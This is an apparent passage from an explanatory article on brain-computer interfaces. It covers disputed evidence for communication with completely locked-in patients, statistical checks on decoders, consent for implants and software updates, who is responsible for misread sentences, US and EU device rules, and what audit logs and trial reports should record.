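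The German Research Foundation (DFG), which had funded the research, also investigated. According to the DFG's *Scientific Misconduct* (2019), Birbaumer and Ujwal Chaudhary had not filmed all of the examinations, though they wrote in their paper that they had, and had left out much of the data without making this clear. The DFG found both men guilty of scientific misconduct and barred them from applying for its grants, Birbaumer for five years and Chaudhary for three. It took no position on whether the patients could communicate. The journal's editors withdrew the paper that December, citing the misconduct findings (*Retraction*, 2019). The researchers stood by their results and declined to sign the retraction.

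Birbaumer sued the DFG, and they settled in 2022. According to DFG (2022), both sides accepted that the DFG had followed its procedures properly, and the sanctions ended in January 2023. The court made no final finding on the alleged misconduct.

A second claim from 2017 rested on very little data. In *Complete Locked-in and Locked-in Patients*, Guger, Spataro and colleagues (2017) tested three people in the completely locked-in state with an EEG system that vibrated against their wrists. Spüler objected that the claim of communication relied on ten trials and the results were not significantly better than chance. Someone guessing the answers to ten yes/no questions will get eight or more right 5.5% of the time.

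### Spelling by changing a tone

As the settlement was being completed, Chaudhary, Vlachos, Birbaumer and others published a much stronger result in *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (2022). The paper describes a man with ALS who had lost reliable control of his eyes. In March 2019, surgeons placed two 64-electrode arrays in his motor cortex. The team tried for almost three months to decode imagined movements and failed.

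They then played him a tone whose pitch rose when the neurons near a few electrodes fired faster. He learned to raise the pitch for "yes" and lower it for "no". A computer voice read out groups of letters and then single letters, and he accepted or rejected each one. He typically spelled about one letter a minute.

On his first three days of spelling, he correctly copied his own name, his wife's and his son's. Later he asked for his head to be higher when visitors came, requested an album by the band Tool, and invited his four-year-old son to watch *Robin Hood* with him. The team tried the speller on 107 days and got intelligible text on 44 of them. They skipped it on another 28 days because he could not control the tone well enough.

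Three of the researchers rated whether the text was intelligible, and the family or experimenters decided what misspelled words meant. These judgments could turn a short, garbled string into a message, but they can't explain whole sentences, because a speller with 30 options would produce a particular five-letter name by chance about once in 24 million attempts.

The results of the tone exercises don't depend on how anyone interprets the text. Before spelling, the man had to match a series of high and low target tones, and the computer scored him. He got 86.6% of 5,700 trials right. That figure is somewhat inflated, since the team usually went on to spelling only after he had reached 80%. But he scored at least 80% more than 200 times in the 1,176 exercises that the team ran, while someone guessing would score that high in about 0.6% of 20-trial blocks, or roughly seven times in 1,176 exercises.

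Random noise is therefore a very poor explanation. Doubts remain about how the researchers ran the sessions and whether he was completely locked in. The experimenters chose the electrodes and settings each day and could watch the phrase as it emerged, and everyone involved knew the names he copied. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that his eye movements, averaged over tens of trials, still differed slightly between "yes" and "no", and that more sensitive measurements might have found some remaining muscle control. He couldn't communicate with those movements, so the implant was valuable to him either way.

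Outside experts disagreed about the study. Jordan News' *Brain implant allows fully paralyzed patient to communicate* quotes Natalie Mrachacz-Kersting of the University of Freiburg, who called the study solid, and Brendan Allison of the University of California San Diego, who advised great scepticism because of Birbaumer's history. Allison co-authored the EEG study that Spüler criticised. The DFG criticised the view of some commentators that the implant study rehabilitated Birbaumer.

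### Separating answers from noise

The basic check is to ask questions with known answers, such as "Is your wife's name Anna?" Half the questions should have the answer "no", because otherwise a decoder that always outputs "yes" could score well. Asking more questions makes it harder to score well by chance. Guessing would get at least 14 out of 20 right about 6% of the time, but at least 70 out of 100 only about once in 25,000 attempts.

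A good score could still come from a brain that reacts differently to true and false statements, even when the person isn't trying to answer. To rule this out, the questioner can reverse the code halfway through, so that the signal for "yes" means "no". The man with the implant had already passed a test of this kind, since the target tones were arbitrary and neither true nor false.

Repeating a question can make a weak signal more useful. If each answer is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of five answers will be right 84% of the time. In *See, Hear, or Feel*, six healthy people chose among four answers using near-infrared spectroscopy. Accuracy was 62.5% for single trials and 85% when the researchers combined four trials. But repetition can't help if the signal contains no information, and consistent answers aren't necessarily true. A decoder that has drifted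 towards "yes" will give five identical answers. Asking "Do you want the window open?" and later "Do you want it closed?" would expose this, because the decoder would answer "yes" to both.

In a blind analysis, researchers fix the method in advance, and whoever runs it doesn't know the right answers. This guards against the researchers' hopes influencing the results. They also have to report every session. In 20 sessions of 20 yes-or-no questions each, guessing will produce about one session with at least 70% right, which would look impressive if reported alone. Running the whole analysis on shuffled labels, as Spüler did, tests whether the method finds answers where there are none.

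The check could be stricter for spelling. Someone could play a random word to the patient through headphones so that the operators couldn't hear it, and a third person could compare it with what the patient spells. A few successes would rule out both chance and unconscious help from the operators.

Another approach is to start using the system while the person can still move enough to confirm answers in another way. *Long-term use of a neural prosthesis in progressive paralysis* (2018) describes three people with late-stage ALS who used an EEG system with flickering lights over 27 months. One became completely locked in and continued to use it accurately, including to answer yes/no questions. That person's earlier record makes the later answers more believable, but this is a single case.

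None of these checks can verify a particular answer to a question whose answer isn't already known, such as "Are you in pain?" If the decoder is right 70% of the time on questions with known answers, and "yes" and "no" were equally likely beforehand, one "yes" makes it only 70% likely that the person meant yes. This assumes the decoder works as well on this question as on the others, but the person may be drowsier or more upset, or may not have understood the question. This uncertainty matters most when the answer is supposed to give consent.

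A failed check is also hard to interpret, because near-infrared systems often fail with people who are plainly conscious. In *Brain-Based Binary Communication Using Spatiotemporal Features of fNIRS Responses*, 18 healthy volunteers answered six yes/no questions five times each. Even after the researchers combined the five answers, average accuracy was only 67% with one measure of blood oxygen and 58% with another. If someone who is completely locked in gets the same result, they may be unconscious, or they may be answering every question but the system can't decode their answers.

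## Consent and outside oversight

People usually agree to an implant while they can still communicate without one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, suggests that trials of implanted BCIs enrol people who can understand and sign a consent form and can speak or type. The first consent therefore rarely depends on a decoder. Later decisions may depend on one, because a disease can take away the user's speech during the trial and the system keeps changing.

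### What a user agrees to

| What the user accepts | What may change after they sign |
| --- | --- |
| Surgery | Whether they still want the implant removed when the trial ends |
| Recording | Who holds the data, and what newer software can infer from it |
| Retraining | The decoder, sometimes several times a day |
| Help from a copilot or language model | Which goals or words it favours, and how strongly |

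Casey Harrell's system changed a great deal after he joined the BrainGate trial in 2023. Card and colleagues report that on day 281 after his surgery, an amendment to the FDA's terms for the study let his care partners start the system without a researcher present. On day 600, the team replaced the neural network that decodes his speech with a different type. They noticed no temporary drop in accuracy after the switch but didn't formally test its effect. Except when he turned on privacy mode, they also saved the data from every session and used it to train later decoders.

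Harrell used the system at his own discretion, and these changes seem to have served him well. But no form he signed in 2023 could have described the mistakes of a decoder that nobody had built yet. Similarly, a future decoder might find inner speech in recordings that researchers collected to decode attempted speech.

"AI assistance" is also too vague a description for a user to know what she is consenting to. The woman with two cups in front of her may know that a copilot will help steer the arm, but not that it will tend to bring her usual cup even when she wants the other one. An honest explanation would include that example and instructions for insisting on the other cup.

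A consent form for a speech neuroprosthesis should ask separately about autocorrect and autocomplete, because a user might reasonably accept the first and refuse the second. Sankaran, Moses and colleagues, in *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* (2023), compare current language models to autocorrect. They argue that restricting such a model wouldn't necessarily give the user more control, because its corrections usually bring the output closer to what the user meant. A model that instead finishes sentences to save time may reduce the user's control.

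### Why one signature isn't enough

*Consent in flux* distinguishes whether a person validly agreed at the start from whether that agreement still holds after they have lived with the device. The paper is mainly about removal. Some participants agree in writing that surgeons will take the implant out when the study ends, but by then they may depend on it. A woman known as Patient R had an implant that warned her of epileptic seizures. After surgeons removed it against her wishes, she described losing "a part of me".

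The paper also draws on interviews by Kögel and colleagues with nine BCI users, who consistently described successful control as something they did themselves. One said a robotic arm became her arm on about the second day of training. Another said using the BCI meant suppressing all emotion: "You completely have to be dead inside." In separate interviews, potential users hoped for more independence and some worried about their data, but none expected the device to become part of their sense of self. A longer consent form probably wouldn't have helped them anticipate this, since nobody can know in advance how using a BCI will feel.

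Nine interviews can't show how common these experiences are, and not all users report them. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* quotes one description of users as "active operators" alongside reports of alienation and lack of control.

*Consent in flux* accepts the objection that serious illness, childbirth and mastectomy also change people without cancelling their earlier consent. It claims only that a long-term implant can combine several unusual features: the person couldn't have known what living with it would be like, now relies on it to act, and may experience it as part of themselves. The original consent can remain valid for the surgery and the research without settling whether to remove the device years later.

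Another objection is that people can bind their future selves, as they do when they write instructions for their own medical care. But those instructions are for a time when the patient can no longer decide, and doctors don't generally enforce them against a competent patient who has changed their mind.

The same argument applies to software updates, though each one usually matters less than an operation. A user can't know beforehand what sharing control with a copilot will be like. After relying on it for a year, she may not be free to refuse a new version, because refusing could mean losing the ability to speak or use her arm. Her agreement would then be weak evidence that she wants the update. Letting her keep the old version for a while would give her a real choice, as long as the developer can maintain both.

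### Keeping consent up to date

*Consent in flux* proposes regular meetings at which users renew their consent, and continuing ethical review for everyone with an implant. It also proposes making leaving a study and removing the device separate decisions, so that someone could leave the research but keep the implant and receive support for it. China's ethical guidelines of 2024, 2025 and 2026 don't explain how withdrawal should work for an implanted device. Hubei Province has set a price of 3,139 yuan for removing an invasive BCI. The paper warns that, without a similar arrangement for keeping one, institutions may treat removal as the default.

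Asking users to renew their consent after every change is impractical. Harrell's decoder retrains in the background while he talks, and if he had to approve each update, he would soon do so without reading the requests. It makes more sense to ask when a change affects what the system may do or who can see the data, such as when a copilot gets new goals or a different company supplies the language model. Routine retraining could continue within limits the user has already accepted. *Ethical Governance Strategies for the Responsible Innovation of Neurotechnologies*, a review of the field, also treats consent as an ongoing process and says researchers should keep reassessing whether participants are able to give it.

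Adjusting the assistance is much faster than holding a meeting. Sankaran and colleagues want each user to choose the balance between speed and accuracy, and to change it with the situation. Someone might want quick, slightly unreliable speech for joking with family, but slow, carefully checked speech for legal testimony. But a user who turns up a copilot's help may think the decoder has improved, because people judge their control largely by the outcome.

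Harrell's privacy mode stops the system from saving data, but the decoder has to keep running or he couldn't talk. Sankaran and colleagues suggest that users could also turn off the decoding, or even the stream of data from the implant, with a highly reliable signal such as an attempted hand movement or a glance. If the stream is off, however, the system can't detect attempted movements, so the user would need a glance, another physical signal or someone else's help to turn it on again.

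Privacy also makes mistakes harder to investigate. If the system produces a harmful sentence in Harrell's voice during privacy mode, nobody can later examine the brain signals behind it. The software could still keep a count of the sentences he corrected without saving the words, which would reveal a rise in errors but not the cause of any particular one.

These measures work best together. Renewed consent covers large changes, adjustable assistance meets the user's immediate needs, and a recording-off mode limits what other people can learn about her. However, none of them alerts the user when the system misreads her.

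### Giving consent through the BCI

If the user can communicate only through the BCI, the evidence that she consented is the decoder's own output. *Ethics of brain-computer interface in mental healthcare* lists testimony, mental capacity and consent to treatment among the legal issues that decoded speech raises.

Suppose a doctor asks a patient whether she wants to stop her ventilator, and the decoder outputs "yes". The decoder gets 95% of test questions right, whether the true answer is "yes" or "no". Suppose one in 20 patients in her position would want to stop. Out of 400 such patients, 20 want to stop, and the decoder outputs "yes" for 19 of them. It also outputs "yes" for 19 of the 380 who want to continue, so a single "yes" is right only half the time.

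If the errors were independent, three "yes" answers in a row would raise the probability that the person means "yes" to 99.7%. But drift can cause the same error repeatedly, so the doctor should also ask questions with known answers, reverse the wording of the real question, and ask it again on another day.

Even when a system decodes a patient's "yes" correctly, the patient has consented only if they understand the decision and are free to refuse. Doctors often check understanding by asking patients to explain the choice in their own words, which patients can't do if they can only answer "yes" or "no". With a speller they can do it, but slowly. A language model that drafts replies makes it easy, but the doctor learns much less from the answer, because the model can write "I understand the risks and want to go ahead" for someone who doesn't understand them.

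For such a decision, the medical team should turn off suggested replies and let the patient spell the important words herself. If she has a separate channel, such as eye movement, she could then use it to approve the message. Sankaran and colleagues likewise suggest using a highly reliable signal to endorse messages when the stakes are high.

Demanding too much certainty can also wrong the patient. If doctors ignore every decoder that is less than 99% accurate, relatives or the doctors themselves will decide for her, and they may be wrong about her wishes more often than a 90% accurate decoder would be. The standard of evidence should depend on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could reverse it. One decoded "no" is enough to postpone an optional scan and ask again later, but turning off a ventilator requires much stronger evidence.

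For trials of brain-computer interfaces, the FDA prefers participants who can speak or type, and it suggests that researchers consider excluding people who rely on a ventilator. These criteria make consent easier to verify, but they could shut out many of the people who have no other way to communicate. Researchers can propose different criteria if they can justify them.

### Who answers for a misread sentence

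Suppose a hospital patient tries to tell a nurse, "I can't take penicillin". Her speech BCI immediately says, "I can take penicillin". The nurse gives her the drug, and she has an allergic reaction.

According to *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum*, moral responsibility depends mainly on what a person intended rather than on the outcome. On this view, the patient isn't to blame, because she intended to warn the nurse. That seems right, but it doesn't settle who should have prevented the mistake.

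Maslen and Rainey distinguish responsibility for a sentence, which depends on the user's part in causing it, from ownership, which depends on whether its content represents her. The patient doesn't own "I can take penicillin", since it is the opposite of what she meant. She could still share some responsibility for it if the system had displayed it first and she had carelessly approved it without reading it. If she had tried to reject it but the decoder had misread that too, she would have done all she could.

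Users may blame themselves even when they did nothing wrong. One person Kögel and colleagues interviewed said of a wrong command, "I got cross with myself", and assumed poor concentration was the cause. Such reactions are weak evidence that the user was at fault, because users usually can't tell a lapse in concentration from a bad decoder. A company that relied on them would too often conclude that its system wasn't to blame.

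The developer has a stronger duty because it decided how much weight to give the language model and whether the system should wait for the user's approval before speaking. Dropping an "n't" is a foreseeable error, and obviously dangerous in a hospital. According to FDA guidance, a device can be hazardous even when it works as specified, for example if its interface leads the user to misunderstand it. A developer could reduce the danger by having the system show both versions whenever two likely sentences have opposite meanings. The developer couldn't remove every error, though, and checking every sentence would make conversation very slow.

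The nurse's responsibility depends on whether the hospital had warned staff that the BCI sometimes leaves out negatives such as "not". If it had, the nurse should have checked the patient's records or asked again. If nobody had warned them, the fault lies more with the hospital or the developer. According to Medical Economics (2026), physicians may increasingly need to understand a patient's connected devices and software updates as well as the implant.

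Responsibility should therefore fall mostly on whoever could have foreseen the error and had a reasonable way to prevent it. In this case, that means mainly the developer and perhaps the hospital. The user's share grows only if she had a usable chance to stop the sentence and ignored it.

The same approach works for a copilot. If a user tells the arm to pour tea into her own cup and the copilot pours it into a visitor's lap, she is responsible for wanting tea but not for where it went. If she deliberately aims at the visitor and the copilot only steadies the arm, she is still responsible for pouring it there.

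A legal system can make a company compensate people harmed by a defective product without proof that anyone was careless. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Courts can consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. They can also presume a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, which gives developers a reason to keep good records.

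### What US device rules ask for

FDA generally considers implanted BCIs for people with paralysis or amputation to be significant-risk devices. To test one in people, a company or university therefore needs an exemption from FDA, approval from an ethics board, and informed consent from the participants. FDA gives detailed advice in its May 2021 guidance, *Implanted Brain-Computer Interface (BCI) Devices for Patients with Paralysis or Amputation*. The guidance isn't binding, describes the agency's "initial thinking", and doesn't cover BCIs that need no implant. FDA's *Regulatory Overview for Neurological Devices* still refers developers to it.

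Several of FDA's recommendations are relevant to misread commands. FDA asks developers to describe their algorithms, including the inputs, the outputs and what the outputs control. If software controls a wheelchair, computer or artificial limb, the risk analysis should cover hazards from the software and from updates to its algorithms. Developers should test devices in people's homes, since laboratory tests may not reveal the same risks, and follow participants for at least a year. The consent form should use words that an average patient understands and shouldn't lead patients to overestimate their chance of benefiting.

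FDA recommends that trials record all adverse events, including those involving the robotic arm or other device that the BCI controls. These records would include a robotic arm hitting someone, but would probably leave out an arm repeatedly bringing the wrong cup or a synthetic voice misstating the user's opinion, because neither causes a medical injury.

FDA's rules for algorithms that change after approval are newer. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell an AI-enabled device. If FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance, and the plan has three parts. For a speech BCI, it might look like this:

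| Part of the plan | Example for a speech BCI |
| --- | --- |
| The planned changes | Retrain the decoder each day on sentences that the user has confirmed |
| How the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them | Test each new version on sentences kept out of training, and restore the old version if errors increase |
| Their benefits and risks | Less calibration, but a risk of learning from sentences that the user confirmed by mistake |

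FDA's December 2024 guidance calls for the plan to describe particular changes in detail, so "we will improve the decoder" would be too vague. Brown and Szewczyk note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), a law firm's summary, that some modifications still require a new submission. Adding a chatbot that drafts a user's replies would probably require one, because it changes what the product does.

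This approach suits recalibration well, since a decoder that never changed would soon stop working for many users. But the tests in the plan have to resemble ordinary use. Harrell's decoder was more accurate on prompted sentences than in conversation, so an update could pass a test on prompted sentences but make conversation worse. FDA approval of a plan also doesn't replace the user's consent. A user might reasonably object to a change that meets FDA's safety standards, such as a language model that makes her sound more formal.

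Change control plans are for devices that a company wants to sell, but most American implants are still in trials. Dent (2026), for example, reports in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* that Neuralink's pivotal trial will be in people with ALS. During a trial, the FDA oversees changes through the terms of the exemption, as it did when it let Harrell's care partners run his system at home.

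Some of the rules are unfinished. In *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026), MedTech Dive reports that FDA's priorities for the next 12 months include finalising its January 2025 draft advice on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their life. FDA also plans to draft advice on generative AI, which could matter for BCIs that use language models to write phrases or replies.

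### What European rules add

The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts implants with their own power source or electronics in its highest risk class. An independent certification organisation, called a notified body, must assess them before they go on sale. After that, the manufacturer must report on safety at least once a year and get further approval for changes that could affect safety or performance.

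The EU's AI Act adds duties that are more relevant to misread intent. AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if a notified body must assess the device. Under the 2024 text, high-risk systems must log events automatically, and providers must design them so that people can oversee them, interpret their output and stop them. As in the United States, a system may keep learning after its sale without a new assessment if the provider specified the changes in advance and the original assessment covered them.

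These duties don't yet apply to AI in medical devices. The 2024 Act set a start date of August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone it by up to a year.

The duty of human oversight is harder to meet for BCIs than for most medical AI, where a doctor can compare the software's suggestion with other evidence before acting. The natural overseer of a BCI is its user, who may have to send a stop command through the same decoder that made the mistake. A stop button would serve the duty's purpose only if the user could reliably press it or someone else were present.

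### Do neural-data laws cover wrong inferences?

Rules on neural data mainly control who can collect, use and share it. In November 2025, UNESCO adopted what *Consent in flux* calls the first global recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. Its principles are meant to protect mental integrity and cognitive liberty, but the recommendation has no legal force of its own.

The rights that ethicists propose also leave a gap. *Consent in flux* describes four, which Ienca and Andorno set out:

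| Proposed right | What it protects |
| --- | --- |
| Cognitive liberty | Free decisions about one's own brain activity |
| Mental privacy | Neural data, from access without consent |
| Mental integrity | Mental states, from alteration without consent |
| Psychological continuity | One's sense of self over time, from disruption |

In the penicillin example, the patient agreed to the decoding and nobody altered her mind, so the error doesn't clearly violate any of these rights. Bublitz, whom the paper also cites, thinks existing rights to privacy, bodily integrity and freedom of thought already protect people against the main threats from neurotechnology. But the patient's complaint is that the system misread her, which isn't really a matter of privacy or freedom of thought either.

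Data protection law comes closer when it lets people correct inaccurate information. California's consumer privacy act gives consumers this right, and a 2024 law added neural data to the sensitive information the act covers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation includes a similar right. The patient might therefore be able to have "I can take penicillin" corrected in a stored transcript, but by then the nurse would already have given her the drug. California's act also exempts much medical and clinical-trial data, so it would probably not cover many of today's implant users.

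Preventing wrong inferences is mostly a matter for device regulation. Privacy law can limit what happens to a wrong inference once someone has stored it.

### What an auditor would need

To find out why the BCI said "can", an auditor would need a record of each step that led to the word. A useful log might contain:

| Entry | Recorded value |
| --- | --- |
| Neural evidence | "can't" 70%, "can" 30% |
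| Language model's prior | "can't" 20%, "can" 80% |
| Combined estimate | "can't" 37%, "can" 63% |
| Output | "I can take penicillin", spoken without a draft |
| User's response | Selected "Incorrect" four seconds later |
| Software | Version of the decoder and language model, and time of the last retraining |

If the log contained only the combined estimate, the auditor might conclude that the patient's brain signals had been unclear. With separate entries, the auditor can see that the signals favoured the right word and the language model outweighed them. The developer could then give the language model less weight, or make the system ask when the signals and the language model disagree about a negative, rather than recalibrate the decoder.

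A copilot needs a similar log. Nobody could tell from the arm's movement alone how much of the steering came from the user and how much from the copilot. The log should record the decoder's command, the copilot's command, the weight of each, and each goal the copilot considered with the probability it assigned to that goal.

Individual records explain particular mistakes, but regulators also need rates. The most useful would be:

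- **False activations** per hour in which the user intended no output, with day and night counted separately.
- **Corrections**, as a share of all outputs, alongside the share that the user judged wrong but left alone.
- **Overrides** in both directions, meaning how often the copilot displaced the user's decoded command and how often the user stopped or reversed the copilot.

A correction rate is misleading by itself. In Harrell's case, it would miss almost three quarters of the sentences that the system initially got wrong, because he left them uncorrected. A falling correction rate could mean that the decoder is improving or that its user has given up correcting it.

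Even a perfect log doesn't contain what the user intended. An auditor would have to compare it with other evidence, such as short tests with known targets or the user's own judgement of a random sample of recent actions. Asking the user soon after those actions would help, because she might not remember tomorrow which cup she wanted today. If a user can't answer reliably, the auditor would have to rely mostly on the tests.

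The logs would also be highly sensitive because they could reveal what a person almost said, including words she began and then dropped. One compromise is to keep the probabilities but discard the raw brain signals, store the log on the user's equipment, and let her decide when to release it. The system could save more detail around an event she reports as harmful. Developers could still publish overall rates without anyone reading her conversations.

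### What trials report now

Current safety reports concentrate on medical harm. In an October 2026 review, Xing and colleagues report that BrainGate recorded 342 adverse events in its 14 participants, 274 of them unrelated to the device. In the first trial of the Stentrode, an implant that sits in a vein, the investigators recorded eight mild effects in four people, such as bruising at the incision, and all eight resolved without treatment. Neither count measures how often an implant misread someone.

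Xing and colleagues propose a minimum set of data for future trials, including hours of active use, how much the person relies on the device, the burden on caregivers and what finally happened to the implant. The set doesn't include rates of misread commands, corrections or overrides. This is understandable in a review of clinical safety, and they say performance isn't a safety measure in itself. They do count the loss of a function as a safety concern when it could cause meaningful harm or leaves the person with no effective fallback. But a BCI that outputs "can" instead of "can't" is still working, and it could be more dangerous than one that has stopped, because nobody knows to use the fallback.

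Their proposal would still make misreadings easier to investigate, because it treats each version of the hardware and software as a separate exposure. Suppose an arm makes one unintended movement in 900 hours with its original decoder, then five in 100 hours after an update. The combined rate is six per 1,000 hours, which might seem acceptable. But the rate was about 1.1 per 1,000 hours before the update and 50 after it, about 45 times higher. Without the dates of each version, it would be hard to identify the update as the likely cause.

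Voluntary incident reports can't replace these figures. MAUDE, FDA's public database of device problems, can reveal that something is going wrong, but it can't show how often without reliable figures for how much people use each device. Xing and colleagues also stress that their dataset still needs testing at several centres, and that there is no formal consensus on which fields it should contain.

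Trials could report some misreadings without waiting for a standard. Card and colleagues published how many sentences Harrell corrected and how many he left partly or wholly wrong. A trial of a robotic arm could report the same counts for its user's choices, along with how often the copilot changed them.
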